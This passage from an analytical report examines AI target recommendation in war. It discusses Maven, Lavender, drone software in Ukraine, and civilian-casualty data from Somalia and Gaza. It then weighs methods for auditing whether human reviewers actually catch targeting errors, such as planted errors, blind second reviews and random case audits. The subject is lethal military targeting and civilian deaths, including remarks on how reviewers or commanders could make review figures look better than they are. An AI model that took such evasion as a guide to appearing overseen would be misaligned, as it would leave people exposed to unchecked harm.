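Much less is public about Russian software. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Méheut and Konovalova that Russia is developing an equivalent to Delta but that Ukraine is ahead. Her comparison doesn't show who confirms a Russian target or on what evidence. According to Meduza, the only large-scale use of machine vision by either side has been to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen.

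The best-documented exception is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of them was transmitting. They say the code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would pick the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank.

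A missing antenna is weak evidence that a drone selected its own target, since a drone without one can still fly to fixed coordinates. The code is the more important evidence, and the public account of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

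If the Ukrainian account is right, a person chose the place but could not see who was there when the drone arrived. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its intended target. The deaths therefore show what can happen when nobody can call off an attack, but not that the software mistook people for propane tanks.

Other claims about Russia are less well supported. *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that a Ukrainian general said in 2025 that a new Shahed variant picks the most valuable target by itself. But finding a powerful computer in a drone shows only what its software might be able to do.

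### Software, battlefield or incentives?

The battlefield is probably the main reason Ukrainian review is more substantive than the checks that officers described in Gaza. If Avengers detected a man entering an apartment block, the reviewer could see the man and the building on live video, but not whether he was a fighter or who else was inside. Even a careful reviewer using the same software could establish much less there than over a trench.

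Delta does help reviewers by keeping the picture and the source attached to each target. Senior Israeli commanders, by contrast, reportedly received reports that did not show which findings came from an algorithm. Armies could copy Delta's feature in any war. The incentives help review less, because they reward proof of a hit but not a well-founded refusal.

Each person has also made fairly few decisions because a pilot has had to fly a drone to each target. Software that guides the drone on its final approach already shortens the time a pilot spends watching, and drones that need no pilot would let one person launch dozens. The person approving those attacks would have much less time for each target and might have no live picture of it.

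## Does AI target recommendation make strikes more or less precise?

Weak review would do less harm if the software seldom made mistakes. Armies and their suppliers often argue that the software makes strikes more precise. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its AI tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", the NZ Herald reports. But "precise" can mean several things, and software can improve one while making another worse.

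### Four meanings of precision

In the narrowest sense, a strike is precise if the weapon lands where the crew aimed it. The term "precision munition" refers only to this kind of precision, as RUSI points out. A guided 900 kg bomb can land exactly on its aim point and still kill people hundreds of metres away. In the first month of the war in Gaza, the Israeli military released more than 600 clips of its air strikes to show how precise they were. According to Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, investigators compared the clips with local reports of deaths and found that at least 17 of the strikes shown had killed a total of at least 448 civilians.

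Target recommendation software has little effect on whether a weapon hits where it was aimed, which depends mostly on the weapon's guidance. It has more effect on whether the army identifies targets correctly, such as whether a man is a fighter or a warehouse holds rockets. An army may also call a strike precise if it harms few civilians, which depends on the size of the bomb, the time of day and who else is in the building. People may also call a whole campaign precise if it harms few civilians, which depends on the number of strikes.

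The example below uses invented figures and assumes that every weapon hits its aim point. A strike on a correct target kills one civilian on average, and a strike on a wrong target kills three.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share on wrong targets | 10% | 5% |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 10 | 50 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Total civilian deaths | 120 | 1,100 |

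The software has halved the error rate and slightly reduced the harm per strike, so its makers could truthfully call it more precise. But the army now hits five times as many wrong targets and kills about nine times as many civilians. Maven's reported increase from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day raises the same problem. If every target led to a strike, the error rate would have to fall by 80 per cent to keep the number of mistakes level.

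The result is different if the army needs to hit a fixed number of real targets. To destroy 1,000 with a 10 per cent error rate, it must carry out about 1,111 strikes, 111 of them mistaken. With a 5 per cent error rate, it needs about 1,053 strikes, 53 of them mistaken. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America similarly argued to the Post that finding the enemy faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. The war in Gaza still lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025. It might have lasted longer without the software, but Israeli commanders kept asking for more targets instead of treating the number as fixed.

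### How software could spare civilians

The Israeli military mainly argues that its tools show officers more of the relevant intelligence. For example, image recognition can find tiny changes across years of satellite pictures that a person would probably miss and that may indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. The former military leader who described this to the Post gave a figure for the time saved, but not for how many of the suspicious sites had a launcher.

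American supporters of Maven have mostly offered anecdotes. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

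Software that spots a child near a car could save the child, but the two team members were guessing about programs that nobody had used in those attacks. The Patriot accidents show that a machine's label can also cause friendly fire. The head of US Central Command has publicly described a gain in speed rather than precision, saying that AI cuts some processes from days or hours to seconds, as Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

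Better forecasts of civilian harm are a more promising way to save lives. An Israeli app named Map It gave soldiers real-time estimates of potential civilian casualties in areas that the military had told people to leave. RUSI suggests that planners could use such software to compare different bombs and times of attack, and to cancel a strike if every option looked too harmful. The crude phone-signal formula that a soldier described to the Post is a reason to doubt the accuracy of Israel's estimates, though RUSI sees none, given how much intelligence the country has. Even an accurate forecast saves nobody if the commander would accept that many deaths, as when the limit is 15 civilians and the forecast is 12.

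### How often Maven is right

Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Manson's 2026 book adds more figures, though some describe early versions of Maven. According to a review titled *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Engineers then gathered new satellite images and retrained the models overnight, and Maven began to find the tanks heading for Kyiv. Its accuracy can therefore change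 quickly, so a figure from 2024 may be a poor guide to how it performed in Iran in 2026.

It is also unclear whether "accuracy" here accounts for false alarms, which Ukraine's 70 per cent figure for its own software leaves out. A program that is worse than people can still help them. Suppose that Maven finds 60 of every 100 vehicles in a video and that analysts find 84. If the two tend to miss different vehicles, analysts using Maven would find about 94. A Modern War Institute (2026) paper similarly argues that algorithms can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

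The software's confidence scores may not reveal its errors. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

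The survivor, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press when helicopters fired on them. Both friends died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the attack was a mistake even though the software worked well. Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the helicopters hit it, but nobody established who was inside. The commander had troops nearby and good reason to fear an approaching vehicle, and it is unclear what else was known about it. Still, the three men would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed them. Finding more vehicles puts more of them at risk, unless people also get better at telling which ones are hostile.

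### How often people got it wrong

Human-led targeting was not very precise either. For *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times Magazine in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the US-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Airwars counted at least 1,470 civilians killed in Iraq in March 2017, during the battle for Mosul. These deaths all occurred before Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017.

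Khan later obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reviews of alleged civilian casualties and visited many of the places they described. In the resulting New York Times investigation, published in 2021, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at those sites, but these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Better identification could have prevented some of the worst mistakes. But most of the harm had other causes, including surveillance that failed to show civilians inside a building. Software that only recognised fighters better would not have prevented that harm, though software that found hidden bystanders might have.

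A program with a 10 per cent error rate could therefore improve on what it replaced. The Pentagon's reviews alone can't settle this, because reviewers often failed to find the civilians whom Khan and Gopal later found.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most detailed public comparison of civilian harm before and after Maven comes from Somalia. Shabibi's November 2026 investigation, which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, uses records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, gives figures for the two years on either side of that date. The last row of the table is calculated from those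 figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19.

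The higher rate could easily be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Average deaths per strike are even less stable. One more strike in the earlier period that killed ten people would have eliminated the difference.

The rules also changed before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that air strikes had been infrequent until then and increased dramatically afterwards. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.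 An adviser to Somalia's president told The Nation (*Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*) that the president, who took office in 2017, had given the Pentagon a "blank check" to decide where and when to strike. US Africa Command maintains that it coordinates strikes with the Somali government.

The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. Airwars could use its own dates to compare strikes before March 2017, between March and December, and after Maven arrived. If the harm per strike rose in the spring and then stayed level, the looser rules would be a better explanation than Maven.

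It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia found it useless at first and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped detect people and vehicles, although its detections were wrong more than half the time. Maven therefore could not have caused harm or benefit during part of the two years after December 2017.

Better recording could also have raised the count. Airwars acknowledges that the kind of information people share online keeps changing, and outside investigators may uncover more deaths when they arrive. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American strikes have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military admits to five. The lower estimate is below the 104 deaths the investigation counted in four years alone, so the investigation presumably includes incidents with weaker evidence. But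 experts told The Intercept that the looser rules could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, which would hide some of the harm in the later period.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, which a reader might infer from the headline. Shabibi concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. When asked about the findings, Palantir said Maven was critical to protecting civilians in wartime, but the quoted reply contains no figures.

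### What Gaza's casualty figures show

Airwars found that at least 5,139 civilians were killed in Gaza in 25 days of October 2023, nearly four times as many as in Iraq in March 2017, the deadliest month it had previously recorded. More than a third of the lethal incidents in Gaza killed at least ten civilians, compared with just under a third in Iraq. Airwars calls the comparison imperfect because the Iraqi sample is much smaller, and other counts in the same report would put Iraq's share above Gaza's. Gaza therefore stands out more for its number of deadly attacks than for the share that killed at least ten civilians. But the family deaths suggest that individual strikes were unusually harmful. When civilians died alongside relatives, at least 15 members of the family died on average, more than in any other conflict Airwars has documented. That fits the officers' accounts of bombing men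 in their homes.

In 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from a classified Israeli database of named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as reported in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. As of May 2025, the database listed 7,330 members as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead. Israel's public estimates are much higher. In January 2026, the military estimated that about 25,000 of the dead were militants, according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. The table counts all the other dead as civilians.

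| Count of militants | Militants killed | All deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, certain deaths only, May 2025 | 7,330 | 53,000 | 86% |
| Database, certain and probable, May 2025 | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83% |
| Israeli estimate, January 2026 | 25,000 | 71,667 | 65% |

When asked about the database in July 2025, the military did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it said it wanted to rephrase its response and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why. The total number of deaths is less disputed. Reuters' *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (2026) cites Israeli media reports that senior officers accepted the Gaza Health Ministry's approximate count. According to The American Israelite's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war*, a military official then said the media reports did not reflect official data.

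A specific piece of intelligence supports each death the database lists as certain, whereas the military's earlier totals had relied largely on commanders saying things like "I killed five terrorists", according to an Israeli security source. But the database leaves out fighters whom nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group, so it probably overstates the civilian share. Deaths missing from the ministry's count could push the true share back up. Even the military's estimate of 25,000 fighters killed would mean that nearly two-thirds of the dead were civilians.

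Even an exact ratio would not show how well the targeting software worked. An army with a perfect target list would still produce a civilian share of 83 per cent, or about five civilians for every militant, if it bombed each man at home and killed five relatives with him. If half the names were wrong but the army killed each man alone, the share would be only 50 per cent. The total also includes people killed by ground troops and in strikes on targets that no software had proposed. In the offensive that began in March 2025, about 15 of every 16 people killed were civilians, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). The higher share could reflect changes in the rules, the fighting or the software.

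### Data that would isolate AI's effect

To measure whether AI target recommendation makes strikes more precise, an army would have to record, for every strike, whether software proposed the target, what the software got right or wrong, and what the reviewer added. It would also have to record the nominations that reviewers rejected, since a program might look accurate only because people had removed its worst suggestions. Independent investigators would have to establish who died, because the software could seem better than it was if the army relied on its own reports. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

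A comparison of strikes with and without AI recommendations would have to keep the rules on approving strikes the same. Maven spread gradually and had reached more than 60 sites in 2018, so researchers could have compared units that had it with similar units still waiting for it, in the same country and under the same rules. They would have needed about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, but there were only 217 strikes in Somalia in four years.

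The United States declared at least 91,340 strikes in the 20 years after the attacks of September 2001, according to Piper and Dyke, but official casualty records vary too much for these earlier strikes to provide a baseline. Airwars reports that the US military accepted more than a third of the civilian deaths alleged in the battle of Mosul, but only 3 per cent of even the most conservative count for Deir Ezzor in Syria. If the harm had been identical, the official figures would have made the Deir Ezzor campaign look more than ten times safer. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, although it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

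Researchers would also have to measure how the software changes the number of strikes. A trial that gave both groups the same number of targets could show whether AI reduced mistakes per strike, but not whether commanders would use it to order ten times as many strikes.

Israel may already have much of the data it needs to check Lavender's accuracy in identification alone. The database lists 47,653 people whom military intelligence considers active in the two groups' armed wings, and sources say it draws on documents captured from the groups. If those documents are reliable, analysts could compare them with the names Lavender marked in October 2023. A match would support Lavender's choice, and analysts could investigate the marked names that don't appear in the documents to see whether they belonged to unlisted fighters or civilians.

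## How can one tell whether human approval is substantive?

An army that knew how often its software was wrong would still have to find out how many of those mistakes its reviewers caught. The share of recommendations that reviewers approve is the easiest figure to produce, but it doesn't show this, because good reviewers also approve nearly everything when the list is accurate.

### The same approval rate, good and bad

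Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewers reject 20, of which 15 are wrong and five are correct. Their override rate is 2 per cent (20 of 1,000), and their catch rate is 15 per cent (15 of the 100 wrong ones). The table compares this team with one whose software makes only 15 mistakes.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 15 |
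| Rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected and wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 15% | 100% |
| Errors approved | 85 | 0 |
| Correct targets lost | 5 | 5 |

Both teams could truthfully report that they approved 98 per cent of recommendations and that three-quarters of their rejections were right. The teams differ only in the 980 files they approved, which nobody has a reason to reopen. Team A's reviewers were not rejecting files at random, since random rejection would have caught about two errors instead of 15. They may have caught every error that was visible in the files and none of the others.

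The override rate is more useful if someone has measured the list's error rate independently, for example with a random sample. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject. If 10 per cent of a list is wrong and reviewers reject 2 per cent of it, they catch at most 20 per cent of the errors. If about 10 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong, as +972's sources said, officers who rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the names must have approved more than half of the wrong ones.

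A commander could get around this test by telling reviewers to reject one file in ten, but rejecting more files does not necessarily catch many more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 per cent of cases, and most of these overrides (20.8 percentage points) rejected correct advice. The participants caught 39 per cent of the AI's errors and rejected 28 per cent of its correct answers. Their final answers were right 64 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

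That score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In targeting, wrongly approving a house may kill a family, whereas wrongly rejecting a warehouse may cause a day's delay. An army might therefore reasonably accept losing many targets in exchange for a higher catch rate, but it needs both figures to decide.

### What a clock can prove

Software that displays a file can also record when a reviewer opened and signed it, and these times can reveal a nominal review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from Cigna, a large American health insurer, and found that its doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 through a system named PXDX. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total.

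At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said one former Cigna doctor. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, but it did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

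The records are strong evidence that nobody weighed the individual cases. They don't show how many refusals were wrong, because a claim that a doctor refuses quickly may still be ineligible. Appeals don't show this either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would not be reviewed again. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

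Cigna kept these figures to track its doctors' output and sent each doctor a monthly scorecard. Armies that count approved targets per shift may already have similar records. But once reviewers know that someone is checking how long they take, they can leave a file open while they do something else, or a commander can add a two-minute delay to the approval button. It is harder to fake a log of which documents a reviewer opened and whether they looked for evidence outside the file.

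Reviewers can make a real effort and still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes had a defect that produced no visible failure. Researchers recorded the participants' actions and eye movements and asked how confident they were. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. Some ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. If only their time had been logged, they would all appear to have reviewed the work carefully.

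### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant mistakes for reviewers to find. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they spotted it. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener who misses too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

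Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport spotted 88 per cent of the planted items. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real guns.

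American airports had a different problem with tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by US congressional auditors, describes a contractor repeating the tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Officials said screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates were probably too high. They suspected that local staff had failed to keep the tests secret. One small airport had trouble finding testers its screeners wouldn't recognise. A commander who tests their own reviewers could get similarly inflated pass rates without anyone intending to cheat.

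Testing with planted pictures also covers only part of the job. In 2015 undercover teams got weapons or explosive materials past American airport security in 95 per cent of attempts, according to ABC News reporting cited by Good Morning America. That figure isn't comparable with the European one, because the undercover teams tested the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and searches.

An auditor could test target reviewers by inserting a file that labels a real clinic as a weapons store, or one that links a militant to a phone his brother now carries. A careful reviewer would have to be able to find the evidence that exposes the mistake, and the software would have to keep the planted target off any strike list. If reviewers caught 15 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 9 and 23 per cent.

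The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of mislabelled buildings but only 10 per cent of borrowed phones. If the auditor plants equal numbers of each, the measured catch rate is 45 per cent. If four in five of the real errors involve borrowed phones, the true rate is 24 per cent. The auditor therefore needs to know what mistakes the army has made, and can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

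Planted errors also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on the answers. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each kind. Planting errors could therefore partly offset people's tendency to miss rare items, but mainly for mistakes that resemble the planted ones. The catch rate measured in a unit tested with planted errors may also not apply to a unit that isn't tested.

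### A second opinion without the first answer

An army can also give a second team the same evidence, but not the software's score or the first team's decision. If investigators then confirm which rejected files were wrong, they can estimate how many errors both teams missed.

Suppose Team A finds 15 errors and the blind team finds 20, including three that Team A also found. The blind team has then found a fifth of the errors Team A found. If it finds the same share of all errors, there are about 100 in total (15 × 20 ÷ 3), and Team A catches about 15 per cent of them.

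This method works only if the teams are independent and all errors are about equally easy to find. Teams that rely on the same database tend to find the same errors. With ten errors on both lists instead of three, the formula gives a total of only 30, and Team A appears to catch half of them. An army could therefore make its reviewers look good by giving the second team the same limited file.

Showing reviewers that separate assessments agree can make them miss more errors. In the used-car experiment, the AI assessed the photographs and the specifications separately, and some participants saw both assessments. The AI was no more likely to be right when the two agreed. But participants who could see that they agreed caught only 25 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent when participants saw only the combined advice. Mishra and colleagues point out that both assessments came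 from the same model, so they could contain the same mistakes.

### Before and after the advice

Researchers test whether software improves or worsens people's judgments by asking them to judge a case, showing them the software's advice and letting them revise their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. If the advice is correct, the person may switch to it or wrongly stick with their first answer. If the advice is wrong, the person may keep their correct answer or abandon it.

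*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures based on these outcomes:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct.
- Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ all cases in which the person was correct at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose two analysts each disagree with the software on 100 files, and the software is right on 60 of them. The first analyst switches to the software's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right and 30 of the 40 where it is wrong. This analyst's relative AI reliance is 75 per cent and relative self-reliance is 25 per cent, so the analyst is just as likely to follow bad advice as good. The second switches in 55 of the 60 cases and 20 of the 40, which gives 92 per cent and 50 per cent. The second analyst is much better at telling good advice from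 bad, although both switched 75 times.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and similarly argues that rates of agreement and switching can't show whether reliance was appropriate. Many of the studies instead measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). If reviewers can only accept or reject a target, the over-reliance rate is 100 per cent minus the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations they reject.

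The two relative measures leave out cases where the person and the software agree from the start. If an analyst and a program both read the outdated entry for the school in Minab, both will call the school a naval base, and neither measure will count the mistake. An analyst who knows advice is coming may also put little effort into the first answer, which makes the software look more helpful than it is.

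### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn used this before-and-after method with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so 23 per cent of the time. Among people advised by an algorithm, the predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most.

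Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they randomised whether the advice was correct, and their main measure counted a person who corrected a mistake the same as one who abandoned a right answer. Their results therefore show who was easily swayed, but not who relied on the advice appropriately.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and also examined whether people followed right or wrong advice. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

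| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed an algorithm's wrong advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected an algorithm's correct advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper's summary tables show higher switching rates, 14 and 23 per cent, with no explanation for the discrepancy, but the gap between the groups is similar. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their trust in the advice better matched its reliability. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.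 The cadets responded about equally to algorithms and human analysts.

Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the description did not help cadets tell right advice from wrong, because the experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct. The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better evidence that they were less prone to automation bias.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 519 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 0.44) in which cadets would have received an algorithm's advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the algorithm agreed. Because the study counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, it may have recorded some of this agreement as rejection. If so, the 44 per cent figure greatly overstates algorithm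 aversion, and the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is doubtful.

The cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, who came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that West Point's training caused the difference.

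The experiment is still more relevant to targeting than most research on human oversight, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes as relying mainly on artificial tasks. But each cadet judged only ten aircraft, nobody's life depended on the answer, and no superior was demanding more targets. In the rounds used to measure automation bias, the cadets could check the picture against a guide. That task is closer to checking a vehicle on Ukrainian drone video than to deciding whether a name on Lavender's list belongs to a militant. Experienced targeting staff might also be more skilled than cadets, or more used to approving whatever the software recommends.

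### Investigating the files afterwards

Investigations after strikes can uncover mistakes that nobody thought to plant. But if an army investigates only when someone complains, it can overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose Team A's 85 approved errors all lead to strikes, but complaints reveal only ten. The army knows of 15 errors that reviewers caught and ten that they missed, so it calculates a catch rate of 60 per cent instead of 15. Recording unidentified dead men as militants would hide more of the missed errors and raise the figure further.

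Choosing cases at random avoids much of this problem, and an army can do it before any strike. An auditor could investigate all 20 of Team A's rejections and a random 200 of its 980 approvals. About 17 of the 200 would be wrong, which implies about 83 errors among all the approvals and a catch rate of 15 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate would probably be between 10 and 22 per cent. The auditor could also stop the 17 mistaken strikes. Investigating the rejections matters too, because without a strike there is no damage to examine, and nobody would otherwise discover that Team A had rejected five correct targets.

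### What an outside auditor would need

Armies seldom publish data on how often reviewers reject recommendations or catch errors, and they have a good reason to keep some of it secret. An enemy who knew that reviewers usually failed to notice when a phone had changed hands could have its fighters swap phones more often. Commanders also have little incentive to measure how many errors reviewers catch, because a low rate would be embarrassing and might be used against the army in court. Some of the data may not exist, because a system built to track approved targets might not record rejected ones.

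Secrecy doesn't rule out an outside audit. The results of the American covert airport tests are classified, and so is the minimum score for spotting planted images. GAO still disclosed that the covert tests were unreliable and that nearly 14 per cent of airports had submitted no planted-image results for 2013. In a later review, GAO staff observed 26 covert tests. An auditor of target approval could likewise report publicly whether an army measures its catch rate properly, without revealing the rate or how to fool its reviewers.

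*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of what overseers do. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have been trained on automation bias and have a stop button. Cigna's doctors might have passed a checklist like that. A test would instead measure whether reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them.

For such a test, the auditor would need every nomination, including those that reviewers rejected or sent back, with the score and threshold that applied at the time. They would also need a copy of what each reviewer saw, because databases change. Without that copy, investigators may be unable to tell whether the officer who approved the Minab strike saw a warning that the intelligence was out of date. The auditor would have to choose cases and plant errors without telling the unit's commander, and check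 the answers against evidence the army had not supplied.

An auditor who finds a low catch rate still has to work out what to fix. According to earlier work cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The auditor could give similar planted files to several groups of reviewers and change one condition for each group. If extra time made no difference but access to recent satellite images doubled the catch rate, the reviewers had lacked information. If they caught more errors only when their commander stopped counting approvals, the army would have to change its demand for targets.

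## What do law and policy require of the person who approves?

The law of war sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an audit showing that they catch only 15 per cent cannot show whether the law requires more. The main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

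### The duty to verify

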